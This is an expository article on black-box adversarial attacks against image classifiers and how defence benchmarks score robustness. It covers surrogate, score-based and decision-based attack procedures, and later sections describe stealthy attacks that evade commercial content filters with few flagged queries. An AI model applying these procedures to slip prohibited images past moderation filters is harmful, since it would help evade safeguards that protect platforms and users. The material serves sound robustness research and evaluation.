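# Black-box defence benchmarks and whether their state-of-the-art claims hold up

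## What a black-box defence is and which attackers it faces

A black-box defence protects a machine-learning model from attackers who can send it inputs and read its answers but cannot see inside it. Models behind an online service can face such attackers, since a user can upload an image and receive a label or some scores, while the parameters stay on the provider's servers. Researchers have proposed many black-box defences since 2017 and usually test them on a benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of test images, a list of attacks and a limit on what each attack may do. Many of their papers report the best result to date. Two such results are comparable only if both defences faced the same kind of attacker, and the term "black-box" covers several quite different kinds.

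### Adversarial examples and access to the model

The attacks rely on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets them wrong. An image classifier takes an image x, which is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and computes a score f_k(x) for each of its K classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give the usual definition: for an image x with correct label y, a changed image x + δ is an adversarial example if

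argmax_k f_k(x + δ) ≠ y,  ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε,  and every value of x + δ still lies between 0 and 1.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the norm p. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common choice is 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels strongly if the rest stay nearly the same. The definition assumes that a change this small leaves the true content of the image intact. It describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must make the model predict one particular class.

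A white-box attacker has the model's parameters. They can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and follow it in small steps until the prediction changes. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) divides black-box attackers into score-based attackers, who see the confidence scores, and decision-based attackers, who see only the predicted label. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses "no-box" for attackers who cannot query the target at all, which other authors also call "black-box".

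### Two meanings of "black-box defence"

In some papers, the defender is the one who cannot see inside the model. *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) studies how to protect a model whose owner will not disclose its architecture or parameters, so the defender can only send queries and observe outputs. The defence puts a denoiser D, a separate network that cleans up images, in front of the unchanged model, so that f(x) becomes f(D(x)). Training D properly needs gradients through f, which had to be estimated from queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images with 3,072 values each, the estimates were so noisy that the defence largely failed. Zhang and colleagues then added an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and estimated gradients over 192 compressed values instead. Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which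 a mathematical guarantee covers every change up to a given size, rose from 5.06% to 35.50% at an ℓ2 size of 0.5.

A guarantee of that kind holds whatever the attacker knows. For a second task, image reconstruction, Zhang and colleagues tested the defence with projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack. Their attacker may therefore see everything. From here on, "black-box defence" means a defence against a black-box attacker.

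The two meanings overlap a good deal in practice. A test-time wrapper is code around an unchanged model that alters its inputs or outputs during use, and many wrappers require no other access to the model. For instance, anyone can add random noise to incoming images without knowing which network will process them. But some wrappers require more access. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs no retraining and changes only the returned probabilities, but calculates those changes from the model's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Only a defender with full access to the model can install it.

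### Four axes of attacker knowledge

*SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them along four axes by what each attack assumes about the attacker.

Attackers differ first in query access, meaning whether they can try inputs on the target before submitting the final one. A malware author who wants to get past a victim's scanner may have no way to test files on it. Where queries are possible, a provider can still restrict them with rate limits and fees, and the attacker may send fewer to avoid notice. Rate limits can be loose. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019.

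The next axis is the content of the answer, with three levels:

- A label alone. A face-recognition tool that reports only "match" or "mismatch" is the example of Suya and colleagues.
- The scores of the top k classes. Google's Cloud Vision service has tens of thousands of possible labels and no reason to return a score for each. Models from the company Clarifai return scores for at most 200 classes.
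- The scores of all classes. This happens where a service has few classes to begin with, or where the attacker holds an encrypted copy of the model in a secure enclave, such as Intel's SGX, on their own machine. In the enclave case the number of queries is also unlimited.

The remaining two axes are the quality and quantity of the data the attacker already has. Quality is how much that data overlaps with the target model's training data, which can be not at all, partially or completely. Quantity is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. Publicly available pretrained models complicate these categories, because an attacker who downloads one benefits from its training data without needing any of their own. Suya and colleagues classify such attackers as having zero data, but assign them the quality of the downloaded model's training set.

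Many cells of the resulting grid are empty. Only one of the surveyed attacks was designed for top-k scores, which are what most real services return. No attack assumed plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's, though this is roughly what anyone can gather from the internet. Researchers have mostly studied attackers who see all scores or who own data just like the target's. A defence that does well against one of these attackers may not do well against those a deployed service meets.

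### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack the attacker builds adversarial examples on a model of their own, the surrogate, and then tries them on the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to obtain a surrogate from nothing but the target's labels:

1. The attacker collects a small starting set, for instance ten images of each handwritten digit, and picks a network architecture that suits the task.
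2. They send the images to the target and record its labels.
3. They train the surrogate on these labelled images.
4. They make a shifted copy of every image by adding λ·sgn(J), where J is the surrogate's derivative for the recorded label and λ is a small step size. The copies lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes, so their labels reveal more about the target's decision boundaries than random images would. The copies join the set, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
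5. They run a white-box attack on the finished surrogate and send the resulting images to the target.

The method works because two models trained on the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. Papernot and colleagues tested it on models that online services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google had trained for them. These models misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples, respectively.

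Papers differ on what data this attacker has. *Back in Black* (Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 20 later attacks, describes the attacker as holding part of the original training data, whereas Papernot and colleagues stress that the starting set need not come from the target's training distribution. The two descriptions belong in different cells of the taxonomy.

The attack can also be done without queries. The attacker downloads a public model or trains one on similar data, crafts an adversarial image against that model, and sends only the final image to the target. Spoiling the feedback from queries doesn't protect against this version, because the attacker uses no feedback from the target.

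### Score-based attacks

A score-based attacker turns the returned scores into a single number to push down. The usual choice is the margin loss,

L(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x′),

the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest rival. The loss is positive while the model is right and negative once the attack has succeeded, and a falling value shows the attacker that they are getting closer. Two kinds of method bring it down.

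One is to estimate the gradient from differences between answers. ZOO, which Chen and colleagues published in 2017, does this one pixel value at a time:

ĝ_i = [L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)] / 2h.

Here e_i is a change to value i alone and h is a very small number, 0.0001 in the ZOO experiments. ZOO takes the logarithm of the probabilities first, because well-trained networks often assign nearly all the probability to one class. Each value requires two queries. Inception-v3, a widely used image network, takes inputs of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values, so one complete gradient would require 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. ZOO therefore updates small random batches of values and starts with a coarse perturbation, for instance 32 × 32 pixels, which it refines later.

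Later attacks mostly replaced single pixels with random directions. The attacker draws m random vectors u_i, each of which changes the whole image a little, and computes

ĝ = (1/m) · Σ [L(x + μu_i) − L(x)] / μ · u_i,

with μ as the small step. They then move the image against ĝ, clip the result back into the budget, and repeat. The estimate is rougher, but the attacker chooses how many queries to spend on it. Both formulas divide a tiny difference in scores by a tiny step, and a little random noise in the answers can swamp that difference.

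The other method is random search, which does without a gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the changed image once, and keeps the change if L(new) < L(best so far). Otherwise they discard it. Square Attack, the usual yardstick for black-box defences, is a random search with well-chosen proposals. In its ℓ∞ version it runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε in every colour channel. Convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to such patterns.
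2. Choose the side length of a square from a schedule that starts large and shrinks. The schedule halves the affected share of the image eight times over 10,000 queries. If that share began at 5% of an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the side would fall from 50 pixels to 3.
3. Place the square at a random position, add +2ε or −2ε to each colour channel inside it, and clip to the budget. Nearly every value in the square then differs from the original by exactly ε, so the attack uses its whole budget all the time.
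4. Query the new image and apply the accept-if-lower rule.
5. Stop at the first misclassification or when the queries run out.

Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that on ImageNet their attack was between 1.8 and 3 times as query-efficient as the best earlier ℓ∞ attack. On some benchmarks it also beat white-box attacks. An attacker with less information should not do better, so in those cases the white-box attack was most likely failing, for example because of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Random search is immune to gradient masking, but it depends entirely on comparing two scores, so a defence can mislead it by reversing some of those comparisons.

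### Decision-based attacks

An attacker who sees only the predicted label gets no sign of progress until that label changes. The Boundary Attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gets round this by starting from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moving towards the original photograph. Each round takes a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the photograph constant, and then a short step towards it. The attacker keeps the move if the image is still misclassified and undoes it otherwise. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps leave the image misclassified, the steps are too long for the local shape of the decision boundary, and the attack shortens them.

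On VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per value was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Two strong white-box attacks, DeepFool and Carlini & Wagner, reached 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ respectively. Brendel and colleagues also used the Boundary Attack on two commercial models from Clarifai. The attack's weakness is that it needs many queries, many of which test moves that the attacker then discards.

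HopSkipJumpAttack, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, also extracts information from those failures. The attacker first finds a point on the boundary by binary search between the original image and a misclassified one. The attacker then queries the model with B small random changes u_b to that point, and assigns each one φ_b = +1 if the model is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average (1/B) · Σ φ_b·u_b approximates the direction of the gradient without using the model's scores. The attacker takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary by another binary search, and repeats.

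Both attacks search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, while Square Attack searches for any such change within a fixed ε. To include all three in one benchmark, an evaluator has to stop the first two after a set number of queries and check whether the change is within ε. These two attacks generally need more queries than score-based attacks, but a defence that adjusts the scores without changing the top label does not affect them.

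These types can overlap. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that use a surrogate to find a starting point or promising directions for a query attack, or that use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate.

### Defences, and what the attacker knows about them

Most defences against these attacks belong to one of four families. Adversarial training trains the model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Random noise, added to the incoming image or the outgoing scores, obscures the small differences that query attacks measure. Score alteration keeps the top label but changes the scores to mislead the attacker's search. Stateful detection stores past queries and flags sequences that look like an attack. The last two do not stop a pure transfer attack that submits a single prepared image, because score alteration leaves the label unchanged and stateful detection has no sequence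 to flag.

A test of any of these defences must specify whether the attacker knows that the defence is there. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using everything they know about it and respecting only the threat model, the stated conditions under which the defence should hold. The paper notes that earlier work used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, and instead lists what an attacker may or may not know: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, the randomness at test time, and, if the weights are secret, whether queries are possible and what they return.

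That list separates the model's weights from the design of the defence. An attacker may know that a service adds random noise to every image, and even how much, without knowing any of the weights. They can then send each image several times and average the answers. This is an adaptive black-box attack, and a standard attack that doesn't correct for the noise is a much weaker test of the defence. An attacker may also know the weights but not the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested a method for detecting adversarial examples against an attacker who had full access to the original classifier but was unaware of the detector, and the detector still failed.

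*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends that any convincing threat model give the attacker at least query access and knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm. Real attackers may not know for a time which defence a provider is running, but results from unaware attackers measure protection that lasts only while the defence stays secret, and anyone can read about a published defence.

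A defence can fail even after its own developers have tested it with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen defences it examined, which came from leading machine-learning conferences and whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because someone has to study each defence and fit the attack to it. By that standard, Square Attack with its default settings is a non-adaptive test of every defence that came after it, however many queries the evaluator allows.

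## How black-box robustness is scored

When evaluators run an attack on a set of test images, they record whether it succeeded on each image and how many queries it took. They summarise these records in a few numbers, but not always in the same way, so two papers can report different results for the same defence and attack.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, define it over every change that the attacker may make:

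RA = (1/n) · Σ 1[ f(x_i + δ) = y_i for every allowed δ ].

Here n is the number of test images, f(x) is the predicted label, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The attacker may also leave an image unchanged, so an image the model misclassifies without an attack also lowers robust accuracy.

Attack success rate (ASR) has no single definition. Suya and colleagues note that evaluations usually attack only images the model labels correctly, and define ASR as the share of those on which the attack succeeds. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which tests black-box attacks on adversarially trained models, instead defines it as the share of all inputs whose predicted label changes, so a switch from one wrong label to another also counts as a success.

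If A is the accuracy without an attack and the ASR covers only correctly classified inputs, the two measures are linked by

RA = A · (1 − ASR).

Choosing between attack success rate (ASR) and robust accuracy can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 160 of those. Its ASR is 20% and its robust accuracy is 64%. A second model classifies 900 correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 225 of those, for an ASR of 25% and a robust accuracy of 67.5%. The first model ranks higher on ASR, where lower is better, but the second ranks higher on robust accuracy. Under the definition of Djilani and colleagues, the ASR would be between 16% and 36% for the first model and between 22.5% and 32.5% for the second, depending on how many of the already misclassified images change label, so either model could have the lower ASR.

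Djilani and colleagues prefer ASR because robust accuracy mixes a model's resistance to attack with its ordinary errors. That is a good reason when studying an attack, but ASR can mislead someone choosing a defence because it can fall without any more images surviving. For example, a wrapper around the second model could save no images from the attack but make the model misclassify 100 of the 225 fragile images from the start. The attack would then break 125 of the 800 correctly classified images, so ASR would fall from 25% to 15.6%. Robust accuracy would stay at 67.5% because the same 675 images would survive.

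A paper that reports ASR therefore has to report the clean-accuracy loss as well, which is the drop in accuracy on unattacked images once the defence is on. In the example it is 10 percentage points. Score alteration causes no such loss, but it can make the scores less useful. Javeri and colleagues measure this score distortion as the ℓ1 distance between the original probabilities p and the returned ones p̃:

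D = Σ_k |p_k − p̃_k|.

Distortion runs from 0 to 2. A defence that lowers an image's top score from 0.90 to 0.65 and spreads the difference over other classes has a distortion of 0.5. The label is still right, but a company that sends every image scoring below 0.80 to a human reviewer would now send this one. On ImageNet, Javeri and colleagues measured average distortions from 0.11, for noise added to the images, to 0.58, for their own wrapper.

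### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is defined over every allowed change to an image, but no attack tries them all. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, which Croce and colleagues point out is intractable to compute exactly in general.

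Measured robust accuracy can vary greatly with the attack used. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran several attacks on an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, all with an ℓ2 budget of 2. The classifier's robust accuracy was 95.9% under SignHunter, a score-based attack. Under projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, it was 79.6% with one random starting point and 59.8% with 100. Under Square Attack, it was 16.7%. An evaluation that used only SignHunter would have made a weak model look highly robust.

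Evaluators can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy by combining attacks and counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it. AutoAttack does this by running four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Averaging over attacks is a mistake because it can overstate robustness. If one attack breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, the average robust accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who can run both breaks every image.

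Certified accuracy is a proven lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out of their leaderboard because they are often far below the true value.

The evaluator of a black-box defence usually wants to know only how many images survive the best attacker with a given kind of access and number of queries. A model can do well on this measure and still have a robust accuracy near zero by the definition above, if adversarial examples exist but are hard to find through queries. The measured figure is again an upper bound, because a different attack with the same access might have found more adversarial examples.

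### Counting queries

Many papers also report the average number of queries per successful attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, compute their averages and medians only over successful attacks on images that the model first classified correctly. This reasonably describes one attack on one model, but it's misleading as a measure of a defence.

Take 100 images and a limit of 1,000 queries for each. Without a defence, the attack breaks 99 images after 110 queries on average. With the defence, it breaks 30 images after 11 queries on average. The average has fallen by a factor of ten, as if the defence had made the attacker's work easier, although it saved 69 images. The explanation is that the defence stopped the attack on all the images that needed many queries. Only the easiest images are left in the average. (Javeri and colleagues report a real case with much the same numbers.)

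One remedy is to count every failure at the full budget:

| Measure (invented example) | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Images broken | 99 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Average queries per success | 110 | 11 |
| Average over all images, failures counted as 1,000 | 118.9 | 703.3 |
| All queries spent, divided by successes | 120.1 | 2,344.3 |

The third row now correctly shows the defended model as more robust, but its averages depend on the query limit. If the limit were 10,000 and the attack had no further successes, the two averages would be 208.9 and 7,003.3. A median over all images is less sensitive to the limit. With the defence on, more than half of the images survive the attack, so the median is "more than 1,000".

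The last row shows how many queries an attacker needs for one success when any image will do. Such an attacker could also use the low average of 11 to decide when to give up on an image. If all 30 successes came within 50 queries, an attacker who stopped after 50 queries on each image would need about 128 queries per success, hardly more than the 120 for the undefended model. The defence in this example protects a specific image that the attacker must succeed on, but does much less against an attacker who can choose from many images.

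The same bias affects comparisons between attacks. Against one ImageNet model, the ℓ2 version of Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries, while an older attack, SimBA, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many hard images that SimBA never broke. Andriushchenko and colleagues recomputed the averages over the images that every compared attack had broken, and got 352 for Square Attack and 647 for SimBA. This comparison is fair, but it covers only easy images, and the set of images changes whenever someone adds another attack.

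A success curve avoids most of these problems. It plots S(q), the share of images broken within q queries, for every q up to the limit. An ASR is a single point on this curve, so it can't show whether two curves cross. Suppose one defence loses 20% of the images within 100 queries and 60% within 10,000, while another loses 40% and then 45%. The first is better against an attacker limited to 100 queries, but the second is better against one who can make 10,000. A curve that is still rising at the limit suggests that the defence only delays the attack.

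### Success against a randomised model

Everything so far assumes a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. Defences that add random noise break this assumption. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised models from their leaderboard, partly because these models need a different definition of robust accuracy.

Suppose that noise alone makes a model misclassify a certain image on 0.1% of queries. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 queries is

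1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Square Attack stops at the first misclassification. On images like this one, it would record a success about 63% of the time even if none of its changes had any effect, and almost always if it had 10,000 queries.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model's accidental error can be a real success for an attacker, who can simply send the same input again and again. If the model is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N, which shrinks as N grows unless p is exactly 1. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness. A model that is always wrong on 10% of the images and a model that is wrong 10% of the time on every image both have a clean accuracy of 90%. After 20 attempts per image, the first model has been right every time on 90%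 of the images, and the second on about 12%.

Lucas and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They computed the answers for 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and compared the normal defence with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. As the number of attempts rose, the robust accuracy of the normal defence dropped below that of the fixed version, even with 100 copies per vote. Resubmitting an image to the fixed version returns the same answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. However, fresh noise disrupts the comparisons made in a query attack, so fixing the noise may reduce protection against an attacker who searches for an adversarial image.

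Whether the first error should count depends on what the attacker needs. Someone trying to post a prohibited picture needs the filter to fail once, but someone whose file will be scanned on many different machines needs an input that fools the model reliably. For the second attacker, the evaluator should resend the final image with fresh noise, perhaps 100 times, and count the errors. An image that succeeded by luck will cause almost none, while a good adversarial example might cause 90.

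Re-testing can make a defence look stronger than it is if the attack stops at the first error, because an accidental error can end the search while the image is still nearly unchanged. A fairer procedure continues the attack until the model misclassifies an image in, say, nine of ten repeats, and counts those repeats toward the query budget. It also helps to send each unchanged image as many times as the attack is allowed to query, since any errors in this control come from the noise.

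### How the conditions of a test move the result

The perturbation budget affects the score most directly. When Andriushchenko and colleagues raised the ℓ2 budget for the digit classifier from 2 to 2.5 and then to 3, its robust accuracy under Square Attack fell from 16.7% to 2.4% and then to 0.6%. Under the ℓ∞ norm, RobustBench fixes ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Djilani and colleagues also use 4/255 on ImageNet, but the Andriushchenko and Javeri groups use 0.05 (12.75/255), which is more than three times as large. ASRs measured at these two ImageNet budgets can't be compared.

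Budgets in different norms aren't interchangeable either. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, whereas the usual ℓ2 budget on that dataset is 0.5. But an ℓ∞ budget that allows longer changes isn't always the harder test, because the two norms allow differently shaped changes. The same kind of digit classifier kept a robust accuracy of 88.25% against Square Attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 length of 8.4, yet the model's accuracy collapsed under ℓ2 changes of length 2. The attack could concentrate those changes on a few pixels, and the model had been trained to withstand only small changes to each pixel.

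Query budgets vary by orders of magnitude. Javeri and colleagues allow 1,000 queries per image, Andriushchenko and colleagues usually allow 10,000, and Suya and colleagues ran one set of targeted attacks with 100,000. A wrapper that makes an attack five times slower may look excellent with a limit of 1,000 queries but useless with a limit of 100,000. Restarts can also add queries that the stated budget doesn't include. For the ℓ∞ test of the digit classifier, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack up to 50 times per image with 20,000 queries each time, for a total of up to a million queries per image.

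A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because every targeted success is also an untargeted success, while the reverse is true only if the model has two classes. A defence can therefore look more robust when it is tested against targeted attacks. The evaluator's choice of targets also matters, because it is easier to make a model misclassify a wolf as a husky than as a teapot.

Attacks succeed quickly on images that the model barely classifies correctly, so a sample with many of them lowers the robustness score. Small samples also make the score less precise. If the true attack success rate is 30%, a random sample of 1,000 images gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, and a sample of 100 gives about 9. Tests on commercial services often use even fewer images. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023)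 reports that earlier tests used three to five because the queries cost money.

Laboratory tests also often ignore rounding. A real service accepts images whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many attacks work in much finer steps, so rounding erases small improvements and the attack gets stuck more easily. Debenedetti and colleagues ran into this problem when they used 200 images to attack a commercial detector of sexual content. The attack needed changes of up to 32/255 to evade the detector, four times the 8/255 limit they used on their own models.

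### What a query costs the attacker

Query counts matter because each query can cost the attacker money, take time or increase the risk of discovery. If a service charges a fixed fee per request, the total number of queries measures the money spent. The time needed depends on the service's rate limit. 10,000 queries take less than six minutes at Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute, but more than four days on the social network X, where an account can make 2,400 posts a day. Suya and colleagues would limit the attacker's own computing time as well as the number of queries.

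The risk of discovery depends on what the attacker sends. A content filter has the job of catching prohibited material, and an account that repeatedly triggers it may face a suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count flagged queries separately, meaning queries that the classifier puts in the class the attacker wants to evade. Their cost formula is

cost = Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

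where c_0 is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the additional cost of a flagged one. The true content of the image plays no role in this count. A harmless photo that the filter wrongly blocks is a flagged query, and a prohibited picture that slips through is not.

The classifier flagged at least half of the queries in existing decision-based attacks. On ImageNet, with the original class standing in for prohibited content, HopSkipJumpAttack needed a median of 1,752 queries to reach an ℓ2 distance of 10, and 953 of them were flagged. The Boundary Attack needed 4,555, with 3,843 flagged. Score-based attacks are worse because they start from the prohibited image and stop when the filter first lets it through, so every query before the last is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical filter would return scores.

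An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Many decision-based attacks find the decision boundary by binary search between the prohibited image and one that passes the filter. To locate it within a thousandth of the distance, they need about 10 queries, roughly half of them flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues instead start from the image that passes and move toward the prohibited one in small steps until a query is flagged. This can take 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. The attacker can also take large steps until the first flag and then small steps within the last interval, which takes two flagged queries and at most about 63 in total.

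On the commercial detector, counting flagged queries instead of all queries reversed a ranking. RayS, an existing decision-based attack, needed 225 queries per image, of which 172 were flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Under the cost formula, the stealthy version has the lower total cost when the additional cost of a flagged query exceeds 0.92 times the basic cost of a query. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations. At that rate, the stealthy attacker would need about 12 accounts per image and the ordinary one about 25.

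Making more unflagged queries to avoid flagged ones is less attractive for ℓ2 attacks. The stealthiest ℓ2 attack reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but increased unflagged ones by a factor of 350 to 1,400. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and X that one account can make 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones, so the exchange could benefit an attacker in some cases, but the benefit isn't clear.

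Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that stealthy attacks give no weight to unflagged queries. In their example, an attack makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. At ten violations per account, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. At 2,400 posts a day per account, the unflagged ones need around 400 accounts to finish in a day, or more than a year on one account. They give an unflagged query a weight of 1 and a flagged query a weight of c*, and adjust the search to the ratio. With c* = 1 it becomes binary search, and with an infinite c* it becomes the step-by-step search. In some settings, their attacks reached the same result with a weighted query total up to 40% lower.

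Even the reduced numbers may be too high for a real attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, argues that a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert a defender. If so, an ASR at 10,000 queries has little relevance to a closely monitored filter. It is still relevant to services that prohibit no class, such as an app that identifies plants, because nothing the attacker sends there looks like a violation. Because the consequences of each kind of query vary so much between applications, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that papers report total and flagged queries side by side, so readers can weight them for their own case. They also suggest scoring defences by the number of flagged queries an attacker needs before succeeding.

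### What a paper must report

Readers can compare a black-box robustness figure with others only if the paper states:

- what the attacker sees and knows about the defence, and which attacks ran with which settings;
- the norm, ε, the scale of the pixel values, and whether the attack had to send whole brightness steps;
- the query limit per image, including restarts and repeated queries;
- whether the attacks were targeted, and how the evaluators chose the targets;
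- how many test images there were, how the evaluators selected them, and which of them count in the ASR;
- robust accuracy, and clean accuracy with and without the defence;
- the score distortion, if the defence changes the scores;
- success at several query limits, preferably as a curve, with failures included in any average;
- for a randomised defence, when the attack stops, how often the final image succeeds on re-testing, and how often unchanged images fail under the same number of queries;
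- total and flagged queries, if the model is meant to filter out prohibited content.

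## 2016 to 2018: the first contests and the discovery of gradient masking

The first black-box attacks mostly targeted models with no defence. Papernot and colleagues had three online services, run by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, train classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, then attacked them with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, about 76 of the 255 brightness steps. The Amazon and Google models labelled about 92% of unaltered digits correctly. After using 800 queries to each model to train surrogates, the researchers built adversarial examples that Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Both rates include digits that the models would have got wrong anyway. A surrogate didn't have to be accurate. One that started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad recognised only 67.00% of the test digits, but MetaMind's model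 misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples built on it. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion paper, reports that such examples also transfer between different types of classifier, so the attacker need not know whether the target is a neural network.

ZOO needed no surrogate, and in untargeted tests Chen and colleagues used it to fool small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on every image they tried. The surrogate attack fooled the same MNIST network at most 40.6% of the time, even with an ε of 0.4 and a surrogate of the target's own architecture, so the surrogate attack's success evidently depends a good deal on the target. On Inception-v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. It ran for up to 1,500 steps per image and estimated 128 values in each step, at two queries per value, so a full run took 384,000 queries and about 20 minutes. In one targeted test, it took 15,227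 steps, or roughly 3.9 million queries, to make the model label a bagel as a grand piano. Chen and colleagues ran the model on their own graphics card, but an attacker who had to pay for each query could hardly have afforded so many.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Papernot and colleagues also attacked two defences, on models they had trained themselves. They used the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that takes one step of full size:

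x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

Defensive distillation trains a network on the class probabilities of an earlier network instead of on plain labels. The attack did poorly when it used the distilled network's own gradients, but it succeeded when it used those of an ordinary surrogate. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that distillation shrinks the gradients close to the training images but leaves the boundaries between classes roughly where they were. They called this effect gradient masking. The surrogate still has usable gradients, which the attacker can follow to find inputs that the distilled network also misclassifies.

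How well adversarial training worked depended on the size of the changes used in training. A network trained on changes of 0.15 misclassified 10.12% of the adversarial examples built from the network's own gradients with an ε of 0.3, but 38.54% of those built from a surrogate's. When the training changes were 0.3, the rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training on larger changes prevented the black-box attack.

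A team at Google had adversarially trained Inception-v3 on ImageNet, using a single-step attack with an ε of up to 16/256. The model resisted single-step attacks but not iterative ones, which take many small steps. Because iterative examples rarely transferred between models, the team expected the model to be safe from black-box attackers. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that it was still vulnerable to them.

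Single-step training minimises the loss on the examples that a single-step attack produces, and a network can reach a low loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change to an image raises the loss much. Or its loss surface can become so sharply curved near each image that a single gradient points in a poor direction, so the attack produces weak examples while strong ones remain nearby. Tramèr and colleagues found signs of the second. Examples built on the trained model were weaker even against undefended models, and the trained model's error rose from 26.6% to 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient.

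### Training on other models' adversarial examples

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial examples from other, fixed models, so the network being trained cannot lower its training loss by making those examples weaker. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the trained networks with examples built on models that had not been used in the training. The table gives error rates on ImageNet with an ε of 16/256, where lower is better for the defender.

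| Network and training | No attack | White-box, single step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble (two fixed models) | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
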